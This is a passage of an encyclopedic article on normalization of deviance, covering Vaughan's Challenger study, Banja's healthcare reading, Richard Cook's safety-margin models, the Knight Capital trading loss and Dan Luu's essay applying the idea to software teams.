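# Normalization of deviance in software engineering and operations

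## Vaughan's study of Challenger and its reading in medicine, 1996 to 2010

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept something that, by its own earlier standards or an outsider's, is a warning or a violation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which she enlarged in 2016. The book explains how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 although its engineers had known for years about damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died. Safety researchers have since applied the phrase to hospitals, refineries and railways, and software engineers have adopted it too.

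A typical software case is much smaller. Programmers run automated tests on each change before they release it. Suppose that one test is "flaky", failing about one time in ten on code that nobody has touched. The first engineer to see the failure investigates, finds nothing, runs the test again and sees it pass. Six months later everyone reruns it without looking, and new colleagues pick up the habit in their first week. Then a real but intermittent fault makes the same test fail, and someone reruns it as usual. Engineers call this normalization of deviance because it resembles the shuttle disaster in outline. A warning appeared, no harm followed, and people adjusted their idea of normal to fit. How close the resemblance is depends on which meaning of the phrase they intend, because it acquired a second one in medicine.

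### The joint and the cycle

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and two rubberlike O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were meant to seal hot combustion gas inside each joint. Engineers expected no damage to these rings, but on several flights gas charred the primary ring or ate into it (erosion), and sometimes gas got past it (blow-by). The worst case before Challenger came in January 1985, on a flight with a calculated ring temperature of 53°F. One primary ring eroded so badly that it never sealed, but the secondary ring held. One could conclude from this either that the joint had failed or that the backup had worked.

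Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for people who fight wildland fires, gives her plainest definition. Managers and engineers "normalized" a deviation when, in official decisions, they took information that they had first viewed as a sign of danger and reinterpreted it as acceptable. She found them doing this in the same sequence, launch after launch. A reader of her book, commenting on the LessWrong post *normalization of deviance*, lists the five steps, which events at NASA can illustrate:

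1. A signal of potential danger appears. Engineers examine a returned booster and find a damaged ring.
2. An official act acknowledges the danger. In 1985, after extensive damage on one mission, NASA managers placed a formal "launch constraint" on the boosters.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They traced some damage to causes as small as a piece of lint, and their analysis showed that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.
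4. An official act accepts the risk. The booster project manager waived the constraint before each of that year's remaining flights.
5. The shuttle launches.

When the shuttle returned safely, the damage that reviewers had accepted became the baseline for the next review. As a hypothetical example, suppose the design allows no erosion, but reviewers accept 1 millimetre after one flight. If a later flight shows 1.5 millimetres, that is only 0.5 millimetres more than they accepted before, but 1.5 millimetres more than the design allows. Reviewers who always compare new damage with what they last accepted can move far from the design in steps that each look small. The first acceptance therefore mattered most. One manager told Vaughan that "You can't go back" once it has been made.

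The pattern of the evidence helped the engineers accept the damage. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by a repair and then several clean flights. Others were weak, because the engineers suspected that cold had caused the January 1985 damage but thought another such run of freezing Florida nights was unlikely. From the middle of 1985, erosion occurred on every flight and became routine. By then the engineers had adopted a procedure that positioned the rings properly but also made erosion more likely, so they took the erosion as proof that they understood the joint.

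Engineers are doing their job when they revise their expectations after a test, and designers of an experimental vehicle will always encounter surprises, so none of this is obviously foolish. The problem at NASA was cumulative. Each review covered whether the latest damage was tolerable, but nobody was responsible for judging how far expectations had shifted since the first flights and whether that total shift was acceptable.

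### From misconduct to mistake

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), her account of how she built the theory, Vaughan explains that she first approached Challenger as a case of organizational misconduct. In 1986 she was writing a book that covered corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted a case to compare with them. NASA seemed ideal because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had described a flawed decision process, with failures in communication and a conflict between engineering data and management judgment. Journalists had also written that managers knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule.

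Vaughan's definition of misconduct required broken rules, so she checked the three most controversial violations alleged by the Commission against NASA's own procedures. She writes that her hypothesis "went into the trash can" when she discovered, in the thirteenth month of the project, that all three actions had complied with those procedures.

The launch constraint shows how the misreading arose. Commission members, who took "waive" to mean "ignore", asked angrily why anyone would waive a constraint. At NASA, a constraint triggered an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review. Commission members also misunderstood the phrase "acceptable risk". The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, saw it on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. But the Commission had pulled only the booster charts.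 Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a 1981 NASA document that required engineers to judge before every flight whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The Commission also misreported a famous 1977 warning by the technician Leon Ray. It said he had called the joint design unacceptable, but he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable and had listed design options that would cure the problem.

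Vaughan drew on over 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, the public hearings, and her own conversations with the people involved. She spent most of a decade on the study, while the Commission had three months. She concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves concluded in earlier analyses that the joint was safe to fly.

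To explain why nobody stepped in, Vaughan points to schedule and budget pressures that both managers and engineers took for granted, and to what she calls structural secrecy, the way an organization's layers hide how serious a problem is from people who know it exists. NASA's pre-launch review had four tiers. Engineers at the lowest tier argued for a day over thick packets of charts, but by the top tier the same material filled two pages and took ten minutes.

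The decision on the night before the launch followed the same pattern. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster motors, advised by teleconference against launching below 53°F. But their charts also included data suggesting that the rings would work at 30°F, and a record of trouble on the warmest launch, at 75°F. NASA managers demanded the quantitative proof that their procedures required for any engineering recommendation. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. Vaughan observes that the participants applied their usual rules to a situation those rules did not fit.

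Vaughan's study provides its strongest evidence where it relies on documents people wrote before the accident, because hindsight bias, the tendency to see past signs as clearer than they were, could not have affected them. The study is less useful for prediction because it reconstructs the decision history of the boosters, the part that failed. NASA accepted anomalies in many other parts, and without similar histories of those, nobody can say how often the same cycle ended harmlessly. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, raised a moral objection, telling Vaughan "You make us sound like puppets" after he read her draft.

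### Banja and the broken rule

Medicine had at least one reader who kept close to the original. A note on Vaughan's book at AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, describes people who fit warnings into a prevailing belief when the warnings should have made them doubt it. The medical ethicist John Banja took another route. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, defines a deviation as an outright violation of an operational rule, or a departure from a required standard large enough to raise the risk to patients unreasonably. Such violations become normal once staff repeat them so often that they regard them as routine and sensible. Banja gives seven reasons why this happens:

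1. Staff think the rule stupid or inefficient. Nurses in a neonatal unit were supposed to call a colleague to witness the disposal of leftover drugs, and shared their passwords instead.
2. Knowledge is imperfect and uneven. New graduates may learn the deviation as if it were the standard.
3. The work itself, or new technology, disrupts settled practice. Hospital staff still tape passwords to monitors.
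4. Staff break the rule for the patient's good. A phlebotomist tore the fingertip off her glove so that she could feel a baby's vein and avoid repeated needle sticks.
5. People believe that the rule does not apply to them, because they would never do what it exists to prevent.
6. Workers are afraid to speak up. In a survey of more than 1,700 healthcare professionals, respondents described confronting such colleagues as somewhere between difficult and impossible.
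7. Leaders withhold or dilute findings about problems. A hospital may tolerate its only neurosurgeon's behaviour for fear of losing the revenue.

His most serious example comes from a negligence case in which he served as an expert witness. A surgeon wanted an x-ray of a patient's abdomen and asked the anesthesiologist to switch off the ventilator for a few seconds. The anesthesiologist never got it running again. No alarm sounded, because someone had deliberately set the operating room's anesthesia alarms and monitors to "suspend indefinite". The patient went without oxygen long enough to fall into a vegetative state. Staff disconnected her from the ventilator nine days later, and she died two days after that.

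The case shows the harm that can follow when a safeguard is disabled, but it is weaker evidence for normalization. Banja can only suggest that the staff "possibly" found the beeping irritating, and he does not say how long the alarms had been off or whether anyone in the room still thought of the setting as a breach. His other examples are mostly anecdotes that clinicians told him or that he took from a survey report. They make the seven reasons plausible but don't show how common each one is. Even so, the programmer Dan Luu relied on Banja's list in a 2015 essay about software companies.

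### Two meanings, two remedies

Banja cites Vaughan for the idea, yet he places Challenger among disasters where "protocol violations" occurred years beforehand, the reading she had spent a decade overturning. Her concept is widely confused with rule-breaking. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier repeats a definition attributed to Vaughan, in which people grow used to deviant behaviour although "they far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety." Vaughan herself, however, wrote in *Theorizing disaster* that her concept also helps to explain misconduct where it does occur, and her article for firefighters gives reasons for rule-breaking that overlap with Banja's: the rule is unclear, new, or in the way of the job.

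| | Anomalies accepted through official procedure | Known rules broken by custom |
|---|---|---|
| What departs from the norm | The behaviour of a machine | The behaviour of staff |
| What happens to the rule | People follow it, and the limit of acceptable risk moves | The written rule stays put and people stop following it |
| What an auditor finds | Signed reviews and waivers | A gap between the manual and the ward |
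| Typical case | O-ring erosion | Suspended alarms |

When staff break a known rule, a manager can compare practice with the manual and then either enforce the rule or fix it. Banja wants leaders to require front-line staff to keep renewing their commitment to patient safety, and several of his seven reasons suggest more specific steps, such as explaining what the rule is for, making compliance quicker and protecting people who object. Enforcement can work, as it did with the phlebotomist, who stopped tearing her gloves after three blunt confrontations with her supervisor.

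The same programme would have corrected nothing in the booster project, because everyone there was complying. The project lacked someone to compare each new result with the original design prediction, and reviewers who could run their own tests and did not depend on the project's engineers for information. It also lacked a way to stop a launch on an engineer's worry alone. According to Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects*, NASA instead moved or retired the managers responsible, tightened procedures and began to record every anomaly. Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia and seven more people died. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years, and engineers had accepted it flight by flight.

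The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's argument that stricter procedures do not cure procedural drift, and in 1996 she had warned that the pressures behind the Challenger accident were returning. But the reforms after Challenger failed partly because NASA did not fully implement or maintain them, so Columbia is an imperfect test of her argument. NASA never gave its new safety office the authority the Commission had demanded, and later budget decisions undid other reforms. The board that investigated Columbia agreed with Vaughan, but she had worked on its staff, so its agreement was not fully independent.

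Rerunning a failed test can either break a team's rules or follow them. If the team forbids merging code after a failed test and people rerun it until it passes, a lead developer can enforce the ban or fix the test. If the team has investigated the failures, filed a ticket and formally listed the test as unreliable, reminding people to follow the process will change nothing because they already are.

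### What researchers have studied since

Later research has mostly merged the two meanings. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) define the concept as the gradual acceptance of deviant "observations and practices", which covers both. They trace it to people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences, which fits Banja's nurses better than NASA's engineers. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 distinct items and kept 33. From these they built a model of a loop in which a deviation causes no harm, so the risk seems smaller and people deviate further. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures encourage further deviation.

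The studies behind the review provide thin evidence. Sedlar and colleagues report that 21 of the 33 used secondary data and that seven of "the remaining 13" were case studies, though 21 and 13 add up to 34. Few of the researchers observed work directly. One team that did learned that on some journeys train drivers routinely run under continuous caution signals and never see a clear one. The review also cites a count of shuttle anomaly reports, which fell over time before each of the two disasters. The researchers who made the count think engineers had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. Successful repairs would also lower the count, so the totals alone do not show why it fell. Sedlar and colleagues call their own model preliminary and untested, and a single coder sorted the material for it.

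The reviewers' tallies show the split between the meanings. Eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries discuss how people come to perceive less risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare do. Eleven of the healthcare papers discuss production pressure. The reviewers suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals keeps the subject hidden. A simpler possibility is that medical authors, like Banja, were mostly writing about shortcuts.

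None of the 33 studies concerns software. They cover healthcare, energy, processing, aviation, rail, firefighting, food production and industry in general. Software was likely to be absent because Sedlar and colleagues included only high-risk industries, reasoning that people deviate for different reasons where no one's physical safety is at stake. The review therefore does not show whether anyone had studied programmers. An engineer who applies the concept to a test suite is extending it to a setting that the reviewers deliberately excluded.

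## Richard Cook's account of shrinking safety margins, 1998 to 2014

Richard Cook brought another strand of safety research to software engineers. He started out as a programmer in the 1970s, became an anesthesiologist, and studied how operating-room staff cope when equipment and plans go wrong. His colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs, the consulting firm he helped found, describe his career in an obituary, *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022). In 1998 he summarized the field's main findings on two pages of card stock, so that people could look them up easily in the days before Google.

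### Eighteen points on a card

Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* makes 18 short points about hospitals, transport, power generation and similar systems. Several describe conditions familiar to anyone who runs a large website. Complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe happens only when several small failures coincide. A working system therefore always contains latent faults that cannot cause an accident by themselves and that staff treat as minor (point 4). An online shop might have a dead backup database, an out-of-date recovery script and a disabled monitoring check without customers noticing. Cook calls this running in degraded mode and considers it normal (point 5). The system keeps working because it has redundant parts and because people work around whatever is broken.

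Suppose the shop's main database then fails and the site goes down for a day. In Cook's view, only the combination of faults was enough to cause the outage, and naming one of them as the "root cause" satisfies a social need to blame something specific (point 7). Knowing the outcome makes the dead backup look like an obvious warning, although the day before it was one open ticket among a hundred (point 8). Before the outage, the staff had kept the shop running through many smaller troubles, mostly by choosing a familiar routine and sometimes by inventing a new one. Cook thinks people continuously create safety this way (point 17).

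Cook does not mention Vaughan in the essay or use the phrase "normalization of deviance". His fourth and fifth points even complicate its use as an explanation for accidents. If every complex system contains flaws that staff tolerate, an investigator will find a tolerated flaw before any accident, and could find one just as easily in a system that never failed. Cook observes that reviews after accidents nearly always turn up a history of near-accidents, and he thinks it usually naive to argue that staff should have recognised them. To explain an accident by tolerance, an investigator has to show that the tolerance had grown or was greater in the system that failed than in others.

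### Three boundaries and a moving limit

Cook later published a model in which tolerance does grow. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) adapted a diagram that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had drawn in 1997. A 2017 O'Reilly speaker biography calls the article Cook's most cited publication. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. Operators can manage a boiler that holds both steam and water, but once it goes solid its behaviour changes suddenly and they struggle to control it. Cook and Rasmussen thought that hospitals behave similarly when every bed is full.

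The model represents how an organization is running at a given moment as a point inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization fails economically; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, "unacceptable performance", accidents happen. Managers seeking savings push the point away from economic failure, and staff seeking a bearable workload push it away from overload, so both move it toward accidents. The point also moves randomly, which Rasmussen compared to the motion of a gas particle, as Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* explains.

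Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary lies, because only an accident reveals it unambiguously. Organizations therefore settle on a limit short of it, called the marginal boundary, and treat everything inside that limit as safe enough. Deliberately crossing it breaks a social norm. Staff who find they have crossed it unintentionally hurry back, and often call the episode a near miss.

Because people set the marginal boundary, they can move it. A painful and well-publicized accident usually moves it inward in one step. During long quiet periods, economic and workload pressures encourage an organization to test the boundary by deliberately crossing it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". If no accident follows, the boundary creeps outward and the organization begins to work regularly in territory that used to be off limits. Its safety margin has shrunk, although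 the real point of failure has not moved.

In one of their hospital cases, it had become routine to start operations before an intensive care bed was free, in the expectation that one would turn up. A surgical team anesthetized a patient who would need such a bed. Then the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse and had to stay, so the team called off the operation.

In another hospital, patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room waiting for an intensive care bed, patient C was in that bed waiting for a ward bed, and patient D was in the ward bed, ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks. When units depend on one another this tightly, a late relative can delay an operation, and a hospital that has used up its margin in quiet years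 has little room to absorb the delay.

Both cases make it plausible that full hospitals are fragile, but neither tracks a marginal boundary over time. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that this area has few research results and that safety work needs ways to measure it. The model is also hard to refute because only accidents reveal the third boundary. After any accident, an investigator can claim that the organization had drifted toward it.

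### The creeping margin and Vaughan's cycle

Marginal creep closely resembles the cycle Vaughan found at NASA, where damage that reviewers accepted on one flight became the baseline for the next. In both accounts, people take the absence of harm as evidence that the old limit was too strict. But Vaughan's engineers examined the damaged rings and signed documents accepting the risk, whereas Cook and Rasmussen allow for an organization that crosses its limit without knowing where it stands. Vaughan therefore better explains how people came to believe that a risk was acceptable. Cook and Rasmussen say more about the pressures that make such a belief convenient, and in their account an accident can move the limit back.

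Their model also connects the two meanings of Vaughan's phrase, which medical authors had confused. The first team to start surgery without a bed may well be breaking a norm, as Banja's nurses did when they shared passwords. Once the limit has moved, a team that does the same thing is following the norm, as NASA's managers were when they waived the launch constraint.

Cook and Rasmussen cite Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* as their sixth reference, misspelling her name as "Vaughn" and dating the book 1997. They cite it for the claim that operations far from the point of failure migrate toward the marginal boundary, because they take too much money or effort to sustain while nothing goes wrong. They do not cite it for the outward creep of the boundary itself, which is closer to Vaughan's argument, and they do not use her phrase "normalization of deviance".

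### An illustration with three data centers

In an invented example of how the model applies to computers, a company serves its users from three data centers of equal size and wants to survive the loss of any one of them at the busiest hour. The other two must then be able to carry the whole load. Their combined capacity is 200% of one site's, so each of the three must normally use no more than a third of that, or 66.7% of its own capacity.

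| Peak load at each of the three sites | Load on each remaining site if one fails |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
| 65% | 97.5% |
| 70% | 105% |
| 75% | 112.5% |

The team sets an alarm at 65% of capacity. As business grows, the alarm starts going off in the evenings. The engineers find every site healthy and raise the threshold to 70%, and some months later to just above 75%. Nothing breaks, and each site still has a quarter of its capacity free. Then a power cut takes out one site at the busiest hour. The load on the other two rises to 112.5% of their capacity, and users' requests start to fail.

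The alarm threshold corresponded to the marginal boundary here, and the price of new machines created the pressure. The true limit stayed at two thirds throughout. Once the load exceeded that limit, the sites depended on one another like the units of a full hospital, and trouble at one affected all three.

Unlike a hospital, this company could calculate its point of failure beforehand. If its engineers had written down the reason for the 67% limit, they could have noticed the drift before an outage. A higher threshold isn't always drift. 75% would have been sound if they had arranged to switch off less important features whenever a site failed, and had tested that two sites could carry the remaining load. Their mistake was to compare each new threshold only with recent experience, and never with the reason for the original limit.

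### From the operating room to web operations

John Allspaw, who became chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, did much to bring Cook's ideas to the people who keep websites running. In about 2009 he wrote a post titled *How Complex Systems Fail* on his blog, Kitchen Soap, in which he called Cook's essay required reading for the industry. He warned that a team that settles on a single cause for an outage may wrongly believe the failure will never recur. He saw some value in the "five whys", a method of asking "why?" repeatedly until a cause emerges, but later added a note withdrawing that view. He also objected to operations teams using Cook's point about the dangers of change (point 14) as a reason to refuse changes, when they could help developers make each one less risky.

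Jones (2010), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, also recommended Cook's essay to everyone in programming or operations. Allspaw and Robbins (2010) reprinted it as a chapter of *Web Operations*, and Allspaw recalled in his introduction that on first reading he was convinced Cook had written it for his own field. In Kitchen Soap's *Resilience Engineering* (2011), Allspaw argued that web engineering was a young profession and should learn from older ones that had studied redundancy and fault tolerance long before the web existed. After a cloud failure in 2012 took down Instagram and Netflix, Microsoft's *Thinking about complex systems and cloud availability* (2012) referred readers to Cook.

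Cook spoke at the 2012 meeting of Velocity, a conference on website performance and operations that Allspaw helped to organize. According to the notes in High Scalability's *Resiliency is the New Normal*, he described a hospital that replaced all its pumps at once. A year later, a fifth of them failed at the same time because their software required an upgrade on a preset date and would not accept new commands without it. Cook contrasted the "system as imagined", which designers draw in diagrams, with the "system as found", which is always changing and under repair. He wanted designers to trust operators with the controls and to show them what the system was doing.

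Johan Bergström, a safety researcher at Lund University, gave a keynote on risk at the same conference in June 2013, two years before Luu's essay. Allspaw was one of the hosts. The Agile Admin's *Velocity 2013 Day 2 Liveblog* (2013) lists Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" among Bergström's topics, just before the boundaries of risk, workload and finance. He advised the audience to keep discussing risk when things look safe, and to watch the gap between the work that procedures prescribe and the work people do.

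Cook seems to have made the connection too. In *The Next Frontiers*, Fishman reports that Cook presented the diagrams from "Going solid" in a keynote at Velocity in New York. In Fishman's summary, the pressures on a system lead it to "normalize deviance" until it comes close to disaster. Fishman put the phrase in quotation marks, which is second-hand evidence that Cook used it. Allspaw made the link in his own writing in October 2013, when he applied the phrase to a trading firm and cited "Vaughn, 1997", the same misspelling and date as in "Going solid". He may have found Vaughan through Cook.

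### Knight Capital

The firm was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The main account of what happened is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to market, and the code reused an on-off flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the part that signaled to Power Peg when it had filled an order, and did not retest it. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, and a technician did not install it on the last of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written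 procedure required one to.

At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Before the opening, Knight had received 212 customer orders that went to Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg did not register that the orders had been filled, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its engineers tried removing the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

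There is no evidence that the emails were a case of normalized deviance, although they resemble one. Vaughan's concept requires that people first took a kind of warning seriously and then came to accept it. All 97 messages resulted from the faulty installation and arrived within an hour and a half. The SEC found that staff generally ignored mail of this type, but it did not find that anyone had ever treated it as a warning. If nobody had, then Knight had a badly designed channel, which is a different problem from on-call engineers learning to ignore their alarms. Power Peg fits Cook's fourth point better than Vaughan's cycle, because it was a latent fault that did no harm for nine years, until it combined with a reused flag and a missed server.

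An earlier incident fits Vaughan's account better. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on a Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC wrote that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly". NASA's managers had likewise acknowledged a danger, dealt with the immediate instance and carried on. But the 2011 loss involved a different desk and a different fault, and a single episode cannot show standards slipping a little each time.

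### The hindsight objection

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), Allspaw objected to the way engineers were reading the SEC's order. He went through it almost paragraph by paragraph, arguing that it could not serve as a postmortem. The SEC's job was to show where Knight had broken rules, but a list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He asked whether anyone would have thought Knight's controls so imprudent if it had lost $1,000, and whether the paragraph about the emails would read differently if there had been one message, or 10,000. He suggested that many engineers were at that moment glancing at alerts and taking them for normal noise.

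His argument is persuasive about the emails, which stand out mainly because everyone knows what followed. It is weaker about Knight's missing controls, a gap that can be seen without knowing about the $460 million loss. A reader who signed as JC replied that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. The November 2010 rule required brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital. Allspaw answered that words like "appropriate" left the details open. They left the size of the limit open, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit of any size, though it had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

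Allspaw's objection also applies to his own use of Vaughan. One of Knight's controls stopped orders only when their prices were far from the market's. Allspaw asked how many successful trades the firm had made while that control let other bad orders through, and compared them with the shuttle flights that returned with damaged O-rings. He concluded that normalization of deviance is "to be expected in all socio-technical organizations". But he did not know Knight's history, and wrote that he knew nobody at the firm. If the process occurs in every organization, it can't explain why Knight failed and its competitors did not. At the end of the post he listed questions he would have asked the staff, including whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. The answers would have tested the idea properly, but the SEC's order does not contain them.

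Cook, commenting below the post, went further than Allspaw and called the objective postmortem "a fantasy". Experiments show that people who know an outcome still judge with hindsight even when warned about it. Investigators also tend to find causes that they think someone can change, which is why reports on plane crashes do not list gravity. His comment applies equally to engineers looking for drifting standards and regulators looking for broken rules. Allspaw (2019) still described the order as a case study in how not to write a post-incident review.

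In his eighteenth point, Cook asks that operators receive "calibrated views of the hazards", so that they can tell how much margin remains and whether their actions reduce it. This is compatible with his rejection of "they should have known", because it concerns what operators can see before an accident.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool failed that test. It showed the positions the firm was accumulating but not their limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. On 1 August senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account whose $2 million limit Knight had not connected to any automatic control. An inspector could have found these weaknesses in July. In the data center example, a calibrated view would show the load each site would face if another failed. It would have shown 112.5% on evenings when the ordinary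 display showed 75%.

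## Dan Luu's 2015 essay and its reception

By the end of 2013, engineers who followed the Velocity conference or Allspaw's blog could have come across Vaughan's phrase there, but the programmer Dan Luu had not. In his 2015 essay, *normalization of deviance*, he thanks Sophie Smithburg and Marc Brooker for introducing him to the term and says he has never seen it applied to software.

Luu designed processors at a small startup before he moved to Google and then to Microsoft. He was working on faster virtual networks at Microsoft when he appeared on the programming podcast Ruby Rogues, in the episode *The Normalization of Deviance with Dan Luu* (2016). He said he wrote the essay partly because of practices on his own team. Friends at other companies had also told him that they had no tests, or no version control, which is software that records every change to a program so that people can trace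 and undo it.

### Earlier uses

At least four people outside the Velocity circle had already applied the phrase to software or IT. The earliest known example is *Fight the Slack*, an April 2006 Route Fifty column for people in government IT. An editor wrote it after hearing a speech by Mike Mullane, a former shuttle astronaut. Its list of everyday cases begins with "Accepting software defects as a fact of life". Michael Bolton, who teaches software testing, gave the phrase its own slide in *Lessons Testers Can Learn From Astronauts*, a talk at a 2009 testing conference, and also thanked Mullane in the slides.

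An agile coach who signs as Dave heard Mullane speak in Ottawa in 2004 and wrote Practical Agility's *normalization of deviance in software* (2011) for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Challenger accident. An IT consultant found the term in an article about the Hubble telescope's faulty mirror and applied it, in Researcher at Large's *Normalisation of Deviance* (2012), to the open items that a support firm neglects during a rush.

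The phrase probably reached testers more through an astronaut's talks than through Vaughan's book, although Dave did look up where it came from. His argument differs from the shuttle case in a way that recurs in Luu's essay. NASA's booster design allowed no erosion, so its engineers had a written standard to move away from. Dave asks when software defects became acceptable and then expected, but he names no period in which programmers expected to ship without them. He measures the industry against what he believes, from his own experience, a good team can achieve.

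### Nothing to lose, then a great deal

Luu starts with things his colleagues considered normal. At one company, his team used no version control for months, until he fought for it and won. He failed to persuade people to build the program before adding their changes to the shared copy, so it broke several times a day. When he complained, someone told him this was fine because it affected everyone equally. At another office, the managers of the only two teams had been feuding for ten years, and colleagues assured him that things had improved. He also describes companies that sell other businesses platforms that run 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of outage a year.

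Luu argues that founders sensibly focus on growth when their company is new and worth almost nothing, and neglect whatever only protects them from losses, such as security and careful operations. But people at the company still focus on growth and ignore risk after it is worth more than a billion dollars. Engineers who join from Google or Amazon are shocked, try to fix things, and often leave when they make no difference.

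A habit that is right for a company at first can become wrong as the company grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a startup has a one in a hundred chance each year of losing all its data, which would destroy it. Proper backups would cost $50,000 a year. While the company is worth $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the backups are a waste of money. Once it is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

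Unlike the NASA reviewers, who accepted more damage from flight to flight, nobody at this startup has lowered a standard. The practice stays the same while the stakes grow. Jessica Kerr, a host of Ruby Rogues, called this a danger of success, because people keep doing what worked even though their surroundings have changed. As Luu notes in a parenthesis, his "nothing to lose" does not apply to a young company's users, whose data is at risk from the first day.

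Luu thinks companies usually change after public embarrassment, because it gives leverage to employees who already wanted to do things properly. Microsoft took security seriously only after several disastrous attacks, and even then some staff resisted, asking why they should change what had worked. At Google, many internal services have names ending in "z". Luu heard that engineers once added the letter to the addresses of monitoring pages so that outsiders would not guess them. Several Google employees who arrived later deny this, and Luu said on the podcast that he was not completely sure it was true. He now considers Google's security the best in the industry.

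### Banja's factors in software

Luu draws on Banja's paper on healthcare to explain such habits, and gives software examples for six of its seven factors. He omits the factor about new technology disrupting established work without explaining why, which is odd given how often the software industry changes its tools.

Luu puts a November 2014 outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, under "the rules are stupid and inefficient". According to Process Street's *Here’s What Goes Catastrophically Wrong When You Don’t Follow Your IT Process*, which summarizes Microsoft's own analysis, an engineer's configuration change (to settings rather than to the program) bypassed the company's standard process of staged deployment and validation. The change set off an infinite loop in the servers at the front of Azure's storage service, and customers in several regions lost service. In Luu's account, people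 skip such steps because they are sure nothing can go wrong.

Luu tells a similar story about a developer at one of Azure's competitors who was certain that a new configuration was correct and overrode the rule against releasing one that had failed its tests. When the first few machines began to fail, the developer assumed something else was the cause and overrode a second rule to continue the rollout. The configuration was in fact correct, but it exposed a hidden bug in the software that read it. Luu attributes the overrides to people being bad at predicting how one failure leads to another. Companies make strict release rules because of this weakness, but it also makes the rules look pointless to the people who have to follow them.

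To illustrate "knowledge is imperfect and uneven", Luu borrows a sketch from the programmer Julia Evans. A newcomer is appalled by what the team does, and the others reply that they know and are concerned about it too. Over the following weeks, the newcomer's protests fade and then stop. When a second newcomer arrives, equally appalled, the first gives the same reply. Everyone in the sketch knows about the problem and nobody defends it, but they learn from one another that being concerned is enough.

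Luu's software example of someone who, like the phlebotomist who tore her glove, broke a rule for others' good is the second worst outage he can think of. An engineer noticed that a database service was running slowly and wrote a fix. The rule required a gradual, staged rollout, but that would have left customers with a slow service for longer and let the problem spread. The engineer sent the fix to every machine at once, which exposed a bug that took the service down worldwide.

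In software, the "You can trust me" rationale appears as resistance to access controls. When a growing company stops letting every employee see everything, some feel accused. Luu writes that Facebook for a long time let all its staff open any user's profile. He also knows of more than one highly valued startup where nearly everyone kept access to nearly everything after a first or second serious breach. Managers who have made "trust" an official value find it hard to argue for restricting access.

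The other two factors concern silence. Luu admits that he gives some people no feedback because he can't tell how they will take it, and he thinks a culture of niceness can suppress criticism as effectively as a culture of meanness. Early in his career, he suggested to the senior person in his group a safer way of doing something. The colleague agreed that it would make failure less likely and no more damaging, but rejected it because a failure under the new method would be more embarrassing.

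### Reviews, promotions and newcomers

According to Luu, telling people to follow a good practice helps a bit, but enforcing it through code review, where a colleague has to approve each change before it is added to the code, helps a lot. He compares this with hand-washing in hospitals, where signs save some lives but having a person stand at the washbasin saves more.

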